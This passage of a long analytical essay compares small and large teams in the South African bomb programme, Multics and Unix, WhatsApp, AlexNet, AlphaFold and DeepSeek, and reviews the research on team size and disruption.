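Comparing 400 South Africans with half a million Americans would be unfair, however, because the American total includes everyone who built and ran the production plants, while the South African one leaves out people at the uranium enrichment and arms corporations who contributed indirectly. South Africa had about 115 weapon designers and builders in 1989, while Los Alamos had a couple of thousand. The difference is still large, but South Africa was making less than one relatively simple device a year, more than thirty years after others had shown that such weapons could be built.

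South Africa also had an industry to build on. It was a major uranium producer and had set up an Atomic Energy Board in 1948. Stumpf concluded that such a programme was within reach of a "reasonably advanced industrialised country", which has far more resources than the three physicists in the Nth Country Experiment, who worked from a library.

The supply of nuclear material held the programme back. Its engineers had a full-scale device ready in 1977, except for the nuclear material, and no device received any until November 1979. After that, the programme finished devices only as fast as the enrichment plant could supply them, so more designers would not have helped.

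The extent of foreign help is disputed. De Klerk told parliament that South Africa had never acquired nuclear weapons technology or materials from another country. But according to the Institute for Science and International Security, South Africa sent nuclear staff to train in Europe and the United States in the 1950s and 1960s, and the United States supplied a research reactor and its fuel. Later, under sanctions, South Africa secretly imported machine tools, furnaces and other equipment. The institute found little sign that Israel had helped much with the design, and it judged that South Africa depended less on imports than Iraq or Pakistan did. De Klerk's denial may be accurate about finished weapons technology, but the programme had substantial foreign support.

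Most of these figures come from officials who had an interest in making the programme look small, cheap and home-grown. Stumpf and the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons Program* both report that international inspectors spent 21 months comparing the enrichment plant's records with its declared output and found no sign that South Africa had hidden any material. But this inspection could not confirm the programme's staff numbers or budget.

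Libya had little nuclear industry and tried to buy what it needed, mainly from the black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. Some South African companies and individuals also took part in the network, according to the Pretoria study. The network sold Libya equipment and weapon designs, but after years of effort Libya gave up the programme in 2003 without having made a weapon. Sanctions and diplomatic pressure had a lot to do with that decision, so the programme's failure wasn't purely technical. South Africa, by contrast, had produced its own weapon designs and was waiting for material.

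### How well the secrets held

Katja Grace raised the question of how well the Manhattan Project kept its secret. The answer depends on whom it was keeping the secret from. Roosevelt paid for the early work from special funds so that Bush would not have to defend it before Congress, and officials turned away congressmen who asked questions. Keeping the project from Congress made it easier to decide quickly, as secrecy later did for the U-2, but also easier to overspend. In December 1942 Bush guessed that the bomb would cost $400 million, and the final bill was about five times that.

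The Manhattan Project failed to keep its secret from the Soviet Union, the rival that mattered most in the long run. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013), Wellerstein writes that the Soviets infiltrated the project deeply. Germany and Japan learned little, but he attributes this mostly to their weak intelligence services, which missed several prominent leaks. The project therefore kept its secret better from its own workers and legislators than from a determined foreign government.

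South Africa had far fewer people to keep quiet, all of them native South Africans. But it still needed a test site, and in August 1977 the Soviet Union spotted the one South Africa was preparing in the Kalahari Desert and told the United States. South Africa abandoned the site within weeks under diplomatic pressure. Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer who spied for Moscow, later said that the two superpowers had already discussed the programme in 1976.

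Its former employees became a risk too. In March 1994 a group of 16 who had lost their jobs threatened to sell secrets "to the highest bidder" unless they got better redundancy terms, and their old employer had to get a court order to stop them. A small staff makes leaks less likely while a project is running, but it can't hide a test site or guarantee that people will stay loyal after the work ends.

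### Knowledge and production

Spies gave the Soviet programme much of the knowledge it needed but none of the factories, so it comes closest to separating the two obstacles. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years after the Americans. Wellerstein has seen estimates that the programme used about 600,000 people, slightly more than the Manhattan Project. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that spying did not save much labour, though it may well have saved years of false starts.

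Small groups were able to work out the necessary knowledge. Frisch and Peierls did so in a few pages, and the Livermore physicists probably did in three person-years, though they had the great advantage of knowing that the answer existed. No small group managed production by itself. The South African team came closest, but it relied on a state, a uranium industry and foreign equipment. It also succeeded decades after the first nuclear states, so it caught up cheaply but did not get ahead.

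Compute is AI's nearest equivalent to the factories, but the comparison is limited because each new bomb needs more material, while copying a trained model costs almost nothing. The Soviet spies brought home information about the bomb, but their country still had to build it. A spy who copied an AI model would already have the finished product and would need only enough compute to run it.

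## Company histories: small software and AI research teams

Software needs no equivalent of the Manhattan Project's production plants, because copying a program costs almost nothing. Programmers can also test changes quickly. Corbató and Clingen recall in *A Managerial View of the Multics System Development* that programmers on Multics, a large operating system of the 1960s, could install some changes in seconds and more central ones in about ten minutes. Langley needed two months to try again after his first failed launch. Programmers can also borrow much of what they need, such as operating systems, compilers and libraries.

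Software is probably the field where small teams have the best chance of outpacing large ones. AI is a partial exception, because training a large model takes so much compute.

### Unix and Multics

MIT and General Electric began work on Multics in 1964, and Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, joined in 1965. They wanted a system that many people could use at once from remote terminals and that ran without interruption, like a power company's service. Multicians, a website by former developers, puts the team at fewer than 100 people at any one time. *Multics*, by Corbató, Saltzer and Clingen, reports that design and programming had taken about 150 person-years by 1969.

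After Bell Labs left the Multics project in 1969, a few of its researchers, who had been among the last there to work on it, wrote a much smaller system called Unix. Ritchie (1980), in *The Evolution of the Unix Time-sharing System*, names four people in the group but says "we" mostly means Ken Thompson, with some help from Ritchie himself. Thompson had written a space travel game that cost about $75 per game on the big computer, so he found a little-used PDP-7, a small machine that the group didn't own. He soon began writing an operating system for it. The main system software took less than two person-years, about a seventy-fifth of the effort on Multics.

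That ratio makes Unix look better than it should, because Unix at first did far less than Multics. The PDP-7 version had two terminals and kept one program in memory at a time. Its 1971 successor had no memory protection, so whenever the group tested a new program, they risked crashing the machine while three patent department typists were using it. By then, Multics at MIT could serve about 55 demanding users at once and control who could see which files.

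Unix also took a good deal from Multics, including its name, which is a pun on the older one. Thompson simulated his file system on a Multics machine before he had a machine to build it on, and the Unix text formatter was translated from one a colleague had written for Multics. The group had also spent years learning what such a system was good for, so part of those 150 person-years went into teaching the people who wrote Unix.

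Ritchie's best evidence that Multics suffered from its size is redirection, which sends a program's output to a file instead of the screen. Multics could do this, but it took three clumsy commands. Building redirection into the command interpreter would have been easy, but nobody thought of it. Ritchie guessed that this was because the project was too big. People at Bell Labs in New Jersey were responsible for input and output, the command interpreter belonged to MIT, and neither group considered changing the other's program. In Unix, Thompson controlled both parts, and once the idea came up, adding it took about an hour.

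The leaders of Multics largely agreed with this diagnosis. Corbató and Clingen headed one passage "Size Is a Liability". In a team with no structure, everyone may have to talk to everyone else, which means about 5,000 links for 100 people and six for four. A hierarchy needs far fewer links, but staff tend to filter out bad news as they report upwards. At Multics, none of the three organisations would accept another's leadership. Half a dozen technical leaders had to agree on everything, and they often put off dropping a bad design until the evidence against it was overwhelming. When the work fell behind, managers hired programmers because they could get people sooner than hardware. The new programmers then competed for computer time that was already short.

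Some of the best work on Multics came from very small groups within the project. Four people wrote its third compiler in two years, and one person wrote the first debugging system in about six months of nights and weekends. It took over four years for Multics to become good enough that programmers could use it to develop Multics itself, and both efforts came after that. Corbató and Clingen report that improvement then sped up dramatically, and they call the system their most important development tool. Multics is an early, human-run case of a technology speeding up its own development. This did not lead to runaway progress, presumably because people still had to think of every improvement.

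Participants disagree about why Bell Labs left Multics. Ritchie said the project had failed to deliver a usable system promptly and was costing a great deal. At MIT, Robert Fano cited differing objectives and thought the research was essentially complete, while Corbató complained that Bell Labs "dropped out three-quarters of the way through the race". Both remarks appear in a Unix Heritage Society mailing list discussion (TUHS, 2022). The project seems to have been late rather than hopeless, since MIT opened Multics for general use in October 1969, the same year Bell Labs left.

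Thompson and Ritchie still depended on Bell Labs for salaries, machines and their first customers. Their early requests for a bigger computer failed, and Ritchie later conceded that the sum had been too large for so small a group and the plan too vague. In 1970 they asked for $65,000, promising a word-processing system, and eventually got the money.

Multics was smaller than some other projects of its time. IBM's OS/360 took 5,000 person-years, according to a figure quoted by Van Vleck, a Multics developer. Unix outlasted Multics, its parent project. Descendants and imitations of Unix now run most servers and phones, while the last Multics machine shut down in 2000. AT&T benefited much less from this than one might expect, because an antitrust settlement kept it out of the software business for years. It therefore licensed Unix cheaply to universities, and much of the later development happened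 outside AT&T.

### WhatsApp and what it inherited

In February 2014 Facebook agreed to buy WhatsApp, a messaging service, for about $19 billion in cash and shares. WhatsApp had 55 employees, 32 of them engineers, and about 450 million monthly users. That is about 14 million users per engineer, and the price was about $345 million per employee.

Those 55 people were the core team, and they relied on an enormous supporting organisation outside the company. Users already owned phones and paid mobile operators to carry the data. Apple's and Google's app stores distributed the program. WhatsApp found users' friends through their address books, so nobody had to build up a list of contacts. The company rented its servers, which ran FreeBSD, a free descendant of Unix. Most of its own server code was in Erlang, a language that Ericsson had developed for telephone exchanges. Investors had put in about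 $60 million.

The larger rivals were the mobile operators, which charged for text messages, and technology companies with their own messaging services, including Facebook. The operators weren't really trying to compete, because a free replacement would have destroyed a profitable business. Like Langley, they were committed to another approach, though for better reasons.

WhatsApp moved technology forward a little. Its engineers did impressive work in getting a single server to hold more than two million connections at once, but people had been messaging one another over the internet for decades. WhatsApp grew mainly because everyone wants to be on the service their friends use. Facebook paid for those users, not for WhatsApp's revenue, which was only about $10 million in 2013. WhatsApp has kept its lead in users under Facebook, passing three billion, but that lead is weak evidence of how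 quickly a small team can do research.

### Histories without the failures

Most of the people who told these stories had a stake in them. WhatsApp's staffing figures became famous partly because its main investor publicised them. Ritchie, who was unusually candid, said that old memories tend to take on "a rosy glow" and that he would find the early system intolerable if he had to go back to it.

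A worse problem is that failed projects are missing from the record. Corbató and Clingen noted that designers like to hide the versions they abandoned, and that when a project fails completely "one hears nothing". Corbató and colleagues concluded in their own paper that the cost of one successful system is misleading, because anyone starting afresh has to allow for the chance of failure. If a project takes two person-years and one in twenty succeeds, each success takes an average of 40 person-years, including the failures.

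A core group of at most about nine programmers at Berkeley began the time-sharing system CAL TSS in 1968, a year before Unix. Their computer was much more powerful than the one Ken Thompson used to start Unix. The project ended in the early 1970s, and few people outside operating-systems research remember it. Failed start-ups usually leave even less of a record, often only a defunct website.

AI research has a partial remedy because many of its advances came in public contests, where organisers set everyone the same task and publish the losers' scores as well as the winner's.

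### AlexNet, 2012

The ImageNet challenge asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its error rate was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The previous year's winner had an error rate of about 26%, so the rest of the field had made little progress in a year.

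A core team of three people trained the network in five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. They relied on Nvidia, which had made its cards programmable for general computing, and on the researchers who had built the ImageNet collection with tens of thousands of paid online workers. The kind of network they used dated from the 1980s. A group in Switzerland had already trained similar networks on graphics cards and won smaller contests with them in 2011.

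Most of the other entrants in the contest were small academic groups too, so the result does not show a small team beating a large one. The other groups designed by hand the features that a program should look for, while AlexNet learned them from the images. Google is a better example of a large rival. That summer it had reported training a neural network with 16,000 processor cores. Its network learned mostly from unlabelled images and was aimed at a different test, so the results aren't directly comparable, but more hardware hadn't been enough to make it the breakthrough.

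AlexNet's lead lasted about a year. In 2013 most entrants in the ImageNet competition used similar networks, and the winner's error rate was under 12%. By 2015 a Microsoft team had cut the error rate to below 4%. By then, AlexNet's three inventors had sold their new company to Google. They had shared their method in full, so others could copy it within months. The companies with the most compute soon took over, and training a leading AI model now takes far more hardware than the two gaming cards used for AlexNet.

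### AlphaFold 2, 2020

Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and working out one shape in a laboratory can take years. Since 1994 a contest called CASP has tested how well computer programs predict these shapes. The organisers use shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so entrants can't look up the answers.

About a hundred groups took part in 2020. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, won with AlphaFold 2. Its typical error in placing the protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, roughly the width of an atom, against 2.8 for the next best method. The organisers declared the problem largely solved for single proteins.

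AlphaFold is, if anything, evidence for a well-funded, medium-sized team under one leadership, though it is sometimes described as a small team defeating a whole academic field. The paper has 34 authors, fewer than the field's hundreds of researchers, but those researchers did not compete as one team. Most other entrants were university groups with a few students and a grant, and DeepMind's team was larger and richer than nearly all of them. It could also put specialists in several subjects on a single problem for years, while academics had to publish separately to get jobs.

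DeepMind's training run for AlphaFold was fairly modest, at about 11 days on 128 of Google's specialised processor cores, but it relied on a much larger body of work by others. AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures in a free public database, which experimental biologists had been filling since 1971. Academics had also found the main clue it used, which is that parts of a protein that touch tend to mutate together in evolution.

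David Baker's group at the University of Washington came close to AlphaFold's accuracy about seven months later, after DeepMind had outlined its method in a talk. DeepMind published its code in July 2021. It didn't enter the next contest, in 2022, where most of the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Baker.

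### DeepSeek's two models, January 2025

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a general language model, V3, in December 2024. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained further to reason through problems. Both were free to download. Reports that they had cost very little to make led investors around the world to sell technology shares (CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*).

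Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe R1's training in a peer-reviewed paper. For the first version, they gave V3's base model problems with known answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model tried each problem many times, a program checked the results, and training compared each attempt with the others:

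$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

where $r$ is the reward for one attempt and $A$ decides how strongly training encourages it. Suppose the model gets 4 attempts out of 16 right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. A right attempt then gets about +1.7, which makes similar reasoning more likely, and a wrong one gets about −0.6. The usual method needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict rewards, so leaving it out saves memory and compute. With this training, the model's score on a hard American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

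The DeepSeek-R1 paper lists 194 authors. OpenAI credits more than a hundred people for o1, the reasoning model that R1 was competing with. DeepSeek's core team was therefore not obviously smaller than OpenAI's, although the company was much smaller than OpenAI, Google or Meta. DeepSeek also relied on Nvidia, a large body of published research, and funding from High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng.

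### What the $6 million covered

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the figure that alarmed investors, a training cost of $5.576 million. The report multiplies the 2.788 million GPU hours used to train V3 by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, where one GPU hour is one chip running for an hour. The same passage states that the total excludes earlier research and trial experiments, but many news stories did not mention this.

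The much-quoted $294,000 cost of R1 comes from the R1 paper's supplement. DeepSeek ran 512 GPUs for about 198 hours to train the first version and about 80 hours for R1 itself, and used another 5,000 GPU hours to prepare data. The total is 147,000 GPU hours, again priced at $2 each. The $294,000 covers only the step from V3 to R1, so it comes on top of V3's cost, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. The cost table omits preparatory experiments on a smaller model and failures.

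The GPU hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimated from the model's size and training data that it should have needed about 2.5 million, close to the reported figure. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B needed 30.84 million hours on better chips and performed no better, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025). One design choice could explain most of that gap. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, but uses only 37 billion of them for each piece of text. Llama uses all 405 billion, about 11 times as many, and took about 11 times as many GPU hours. V3's design, called mixture of experts, was already public. Meta had chosen a simpler design instead, but adopted mixture of experts in its next generation of models, three months after R1.

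Renting chips for the final run is a small part of what it takes to develop a model, however:

| What the figure covers | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Turning V3 into R1 | $0.3 million | R1 paper's supplement |
| V3's final training run | $5.6 million | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* |
| High-Flyer's 2021 computing cluster | 1 billion yuan (about $150 million) | High-Flyer's budget |
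| All servers of DeepSeek and High-Flyer | about $1.6 billion | SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, early 2025 |

Only the first two figures cover these models alone. The servers were also used for other research, for running the finished models for customers, and for the hedge fund's work. The SemiAnalysis total is an outsider's estimate, and staff would be extra. If the 194 authors cost an average of $100,000 a year each, a year of their time would cost over three times as much as V3's final run. The $6 million is roughly what it would cost to repeat the work on rented chips using the known method. Developing that method cost far more, though nobody outside the company knows how much.

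DeepSeek also wasn't first. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 in September 2024, four months before R1, which showed that this kind of training worked, although OpenAI kept the method secret. R1 roughly matched the full o1 in mathematics (79.8% against 79.2% on the school competition) and scored lower on a test of factual knowledge (30.1% against 47.0%). DeepSeek took the o1 scores from OpenAI's reports. DeepSeek also acknowledges in the supplement that V3's training data, collected from the web, included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 may have absorbed some of those models' knowledge. It denies adding such answers on purpose.

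DeepSeek therefore caught up cheaply with the help of a rival's success, as the South African bomb programme had. It then published its work, and so gave up much of what it had gained. Subbarao Kambhampati, who reviewed the paper, said in the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that the company "basically showed its hand".

### DeepSeek in late 2026

DeepSeek now looks much less like a small outsider. It took no outside money for its first three years, according to Huxiu's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026). In 2026 it raised about 150 billion yuan (about $22 billion) in two rounds, the second at a valuation of 500 billion yuan before the new investment. China Money Network's *DeepSeek Nears $12 Billion Funding Round Supported by Tencent and CATL* (2026) reports that Liang put about 20 billion yuan of his own money into the first round. Investors in the second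 include the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

DeepSeek wanted to raise money partly because it was losing people. The report on its V4 model, released in April 2026, has nearly 300 authors, ten of whom had already left. A core researcher on R1 reportedly went to ByteDance, and others went to Tencent and Xiaomi. DeepSeek's employees held share options with no set price, so rivals could easily outbid it. A team of a few hundred can lose much of its lead this way, since people take their know-how with them when they leave.

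The other reason was compute. Liang had once said that the problem was bans on chip exports, never money. DeepSeek plans a data centre in Inner Mongolia with at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, but Huawei can supply only about 16,000 at first, Huxiu reports. DeepSeek may have other sources. In November a former OpenAI researcher found traces consistent with Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips in the published models of DeepSeek and three other Chinese firms, according to cnyes' *#DeepSeek 新聞*.

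DeepSeek's models remain competitive. The company says V4.1-Flash, released in September, beat its main Chinese rivals on several tests and Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on some (China Economic Review, *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model*, 2026). Both American companies have since released stronger models. From January to July, DeepSeek took in 475 million yuan and lost 715 million. Its efficient methods got it close to the leaders in 2025, and it is now trying to stay there much as they do, with more chips and money.

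## Statistics and experiments on team size

Unix, AlexNet and DeepSeek-R1 are famous cases, but databases of papers and patents also cover ordinary research. Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published the best-known study using such data in *Nature* in 2019, covering more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to disrupt science and technology with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones, as Wu explains on a web page about the study, *Small Teams Disrupt*.

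### What the disruption index counts

Citation counts show how much attention a paper received, but not what kind of contribution it made. Wu and his co-authors used the disruption index, a measure devised by Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith. If later authors cite a paper and ignore the sources it built on, the paper has presumably replaced them. If they cite the paper together with its sources, it has probably added to them. The index is

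$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k},$$

where $n_i$ is the number of later works that cite only the paper, $n_j$ the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and $n_k$ the number that cite only its sources. It runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the three numbers are 10, 4 and 6. The index is then (10 − 4)/(10 + 4 + 6) = 0.3, which makes the paper moderately disruptive.

*Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an earlier version of the study, reported that disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software as teams grew from one member to fifty. A single author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, but 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work, and other researchers took longer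 to notice their own work.

Wu and colleagues tested whether the effect arises because people who like small teams are more original or choose topics that suit small teams. When they compared papers that the same author had written in teams of different sizes, about two thirds of the effect remained. Adding 100 variables that described each paper's topic hardly changed that.

The evidence is weaker for computing, the field closest to AI. The pattern held in 90% of disciplines, but engineering and computer science were among the consistent exceptions. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the database covered only journals. The software data covered 16 million projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, but the citation network used in the 2017 version included only 26,900 of them. For patents, disruption fell with team size when the researchers used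 the citations that applicants had listed, but rose when they used those that patent examiners had added. They reasonably preferred the applicants' lists, because examiners tend to cite competing inventions rather than the ones an inventor built on.

Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Wu and colleagues suggested that reviewers may prefer safe proposals, or that a funded team may feel bound to its plan. Either explanation would fit the Skunk Works cases, in which a demanding customer seemed to do more harm than a large design staff.

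### The argument over the index

The first major criticism is that the index depends on how many references a paper lists. Suppose the paper in the example had cited more sources, so that 46 later works, instead of 6, cited those sources but not the paper itself. The index would fall from 0.3 to 6/60 = 0.1, though the paper's ideas would be the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, point out that an average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. Teams grew over the same decades, so disruption could appear to fall with team size even if neither affected the other.

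They tested this on articles in *PNAS*, a journal that for some years published a longer, online-only format alongside its usual one. The long articles had 39% more references but were otherwise very similar to the usual ones. The long articles' scores were slightly closer to zero, and the extra references accounted for the whole difference.

Petersen and colleagues also objected to measuring disruption by percentile, as Wu's team mostly had. Nearly all papers score close to zero, so a tiny change in score moves a paper past many others. With controls for author and topic, Wu's team had estimated that each extra member lowers the score by 0.00017. A team of eight would therefore score about 0.001 lower than a team of two, on a scale from −1 to 1. When Petersen's group analysed 7.8 million articles and controlled for references and citations, larger teams scored slightly higher, but teams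 of 2 and 25 differed by only 0.09 of a standard deviation.

Faulty data are another problem. If a database has lost a paper's references, $n_j$ and $n_k$ are both zero and the paper automatically scores 1. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024) reports that, in random samples of works with this score and no recorded references, 93% of the papers and 98% of the patents did have references. It disputes a separate claim, that science as a whole has become less disruptive, and *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025) replies that the decline remains when such works are left out. But old papers have the most missing references and also the smallest teams, so the same fault could exaggerate the effect of team size.

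Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the critics had stopped counting citations too early. When they reran the critics' model with five years of citations, they found the same advantage for large teams. With more than ten years, the advantage shifted to small teams, whose work takes longer to gain recognition.

Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, tried to settle the matter by testing every combination of the choices that divided the two sides on 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005. Small teams had a statistically significant advantage in 69% of the 320 resulting models, and large teams had one in 12%. They then dropped the choices they found hardest to defend, such as the five-year limit and not comparing each author's papers with that author's other papers. Of the 60 models left, 58 favoured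 small teams and none significantly favoured large ones.

But the advantage was tiny. On average, a paper by two authors scored about 5% of a standard deviation higher than one by seven. The gap between a scientist in the top tenth for disruption and a typical one was 30%, so who is on a team seems to matter much more than its size. Leibel and Bornmann concluded that, for practical purposes, small and large teams contribute about equally.

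Huang and Xie (2026) reopened the argument in October with *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, an analysis of 47 million papers. When they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until teams of every size had similar reference lists, disruption rose with team size. They also proposed a new index that compares a paper with one of its sources at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. The new index also identifies Nobel Prize papers and other recognised breakthroughs much more reliably than the old one.

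Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) answered within the month with a counterexample in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. In 1995 a team of physicists created a new state of matter, a Bose–Einstein condensate, from rubidium atoms. Soon afterwards a second team made a much larger one from sodium, work that later earned a share of a Nobel Prize. The second paper clearly developed the first, and it scores −0.55 on the old index. It scores +0.61 on the new index, which counts obscure sources as heavily as the famous rubidium paper. The sodium paper scores −0.59 when compared with the rubidium paper alone, but +0.96 when compared with a little-cited paper on trapping atoms with light.

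This is a general problem with the new index. Against a single source, a paper scores below zero only if more than half the works that cite the paper also cite the source. That can't happen when the source has far fewer citations than the paper, so a very famous paper will score well almost regardless of what it contributed. Prize-winning papers are famous, which may be much of the reason they are so easy to identify with the new index. Larger teams' papers also get more citations on average, and that alone could raise their scores.

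In their reply, Lin and colleagues showed that among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams more often produce strongly developmental work. That supports half of the original claim, but it doesn't show that small teams produce more of the most disruptive work.

It is also unclear how much a high disruption score matters. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) argue in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* that the index measures how far a paper displaces its most-cited source, not how innovative it is in absolute terms. A paper that displaces a trivial predecessor can therefore score well. If a longer reference list is enough to reverse the effect of team size, that effect can hardly explain how the Wright brothers beat the Smithsonian to powered flight.

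### Why teams keep growing

Teams have been growing for decades, which one would not expect if small teams had a large advantage. *The Intertwined Rise of Collaboration Scale, Reference Diversity, and Breakthrough Potential* (2025) finds steady growth in the number of authors per paper in ordinary journals, leading journals and conferences. *Principles of scientific research team formation and evolution* (2014) finds that many fields now have a few very large teams, with between ten and a thousand members, alongside the small ones.

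Larger teams also produce more than their share of the most cited work. According to Huang and Xie, papers that won Nobel Prizes had 6.45 authors on average, compared with 2.22 for other papers from the same fields and decades. But citation counts somewhat overstate the impact of large teams, because these teams have more members who can cite the paper in later work.

The economist Benjamin Jones attributes the growth in team size to what he calls the burden of knowledge. As a field accumulates results, newcomers have more to learn before they reach the frontier. People respond by studying longer or specialising more narrowly, and narrow specialists need one another to solve a broad problem. The Wrights could read most of what was worth knowing about flight in a few months, but nobody could do the same for modern aircraft design. An AI model trained on the literature of many fields has much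 less need to specialise, so this reason for large teams may be weaker for AI research done by AI.

### The arithmetic of coordination

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's OS/360 and in 1975 drew a lesson from it, now called Brooks's law: adding people to a late software project makes it later. The newcomers have to learn the project from colleagues who are already behind, and everyone then has more people to keep informed.

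A group of $n$ people has

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

possible links between pairs. The 23 engineers on Lockheed's XP-80 had 253, and 1,000 people have 499,500. The larger group has 43 times as many people and nearly 2,000 times as many links.

Real organisations avoid most of this by dividing into groups. Suppose the 1,000 people form 50 groups of 20, and only the group leaders deal with other groups. Each group has 190 links, and the 50 leaders have 1,225 among themselves. The total is 10,725, about 2% of the original number. The average person has about 21 contacts, slightly fewer than each of the 23 engineers had.

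The saving occurs only if groups seldom need to know what the others are doing. When they need to know more, as with redirection on Multics, a large organisation can miss an idea that crosses its internal boundaries. It can still be efficient at work it knows how to divide, which may be why large groups did so well at building Bombes and producing uranium.

Managers also tend to underestimate how much work coordination adds. In *The team scaling fallacy*, Staats, Milkman and Fox (2012) had 34 teams of two and 33 teams of four copy a figure made of 50 LEGO pieces. The teams of four used more person-minutes. Other people, paid for accuracy, predicted the labour needed. They expected the larger teams to use more, but underestimated the difference. The researchers found the same error in a software company's forecasts for its own projects, which helps to explain why firms keep adding people to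 late projects.

### Teams in the laboratory

Experiments can vary team size while everything else stays the same. Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, recruited 258 people online and randomly assigned them to 47 teams of 1 to 32. Each team had an hour to map the damage from a typhoon in the Philippines, using the same 1,567 tweets about it. The score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of a team's reports that were correct with the share of 49 known events that it found.

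People in the largest teams each put in about 30% less effort and spent more of their time on easy jobs, such as deleting irrelevant tweets. Many complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate. These teams still scored highest. Adding people brought smaller and smaller gains but didn't make the results worse, contrary to what Brooks's law might suggest.

Mao and colleagues then pooled the reports of people who had worked alone, to see what the same number of people would have produced without talking to one another. In small numbers, the pooled individuals did better than real teams. With 16 people or more, the real teams did much better, averaging 0.535 against 0.348. The individuals together found plenty of events, but nobody corrected their mistakes, which accumulated in the pooled reports.

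That result depends on the scoring, which counted every mistake against the group. Invention rarely works like that. Langley's crashes, for example, did not make the Wrights' flights any less successful. When one success is enough, failures matter much less across many separate attempts. In the University of Chicago's *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*, Evans similarly advises research funders to "act like a venture capitalist rather than a big bank" by paying for many small, mostly unconnected efforts and accepting that most will fail.

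Even two people can be too many for some tasks. *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (Straub, Tsvetkova and Yasseri, 2020) tested how well people identified animals in photographs from a national park in Mozambique, either alone or in pairs. The pairs worked more slowly and were usually no more accurate. The exception was the hardest part, naming the species, where people without special training did better if their partner had practised on similar-looking antelopes. The pairs had to agree on each picture, so they couldn't save time by dividing the work.

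Task difficulty does not reliably predict when groups will do better than individuals. *Better together* reports that groups beat individuals on simple problems, although earlier experiments found the group advantage on complex ones.

### Two people against eight

The contrast between small and large teams is much less dramatic in most of these studies than in the famous cases. John Walsh, who studies science and innovation, told The Conversation that the effects in the *Nature* study already appear among teams of one to ten people. By that standard, the Wrights and Langley both had small teams. The largest category in Huang and Xie's data is ten or more authors, so a paper with 194 authors, like DeepSeek-R1's, would count the same as one with eleven. Leibel and Bornmann's sample has no paper with more than 15 authors.

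Author lists also leave out money, equipment and the supporting organisation. A paper by three people could come from a shed or from a laboratory with a billion-dollar machine, and both would count as small-team work in the index.

The databases are also partly selected on the outcome, because projects that fail often produce no paper. Wu and colleagues excluded papers that nobody had cited, about a third of the total. Small teams' papers get fewer citations on average, which suggests that small teams write more than their share of the uncited ones. If so, the comparison leaves out many of their failures.

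The experiments avoid this problem, but their largest team had 32 members, who were strangers and worked together for an hour. Every team also had the same tools, whereas the Wrights and Langley had different ones.

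## How large technological leads have been and how long they lasted

The studies of team size compare how original or accurate teams are. Two collections of historical cases help show how far ahead the best team gets and how long it stays there, which those studies don't measure. AI Impacts, a research group that Katja Grace helped to found, measured how far new technologies jumped beyond earlier progress. Bostrom listed how long the superpowers took to match each other's most important weapons and rockets. Both chose dramatic cases, so neither collection gives the odds for an ordinary technology.

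### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. The researchers wanted to know how often technological progress is discontinuous, as a starting point for judging whether progress in AI will be. They began with inventions people thought of as sudden, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each, they chose a measure, such as pounds of cotton ginned per person per day, and collected historical figures for it.

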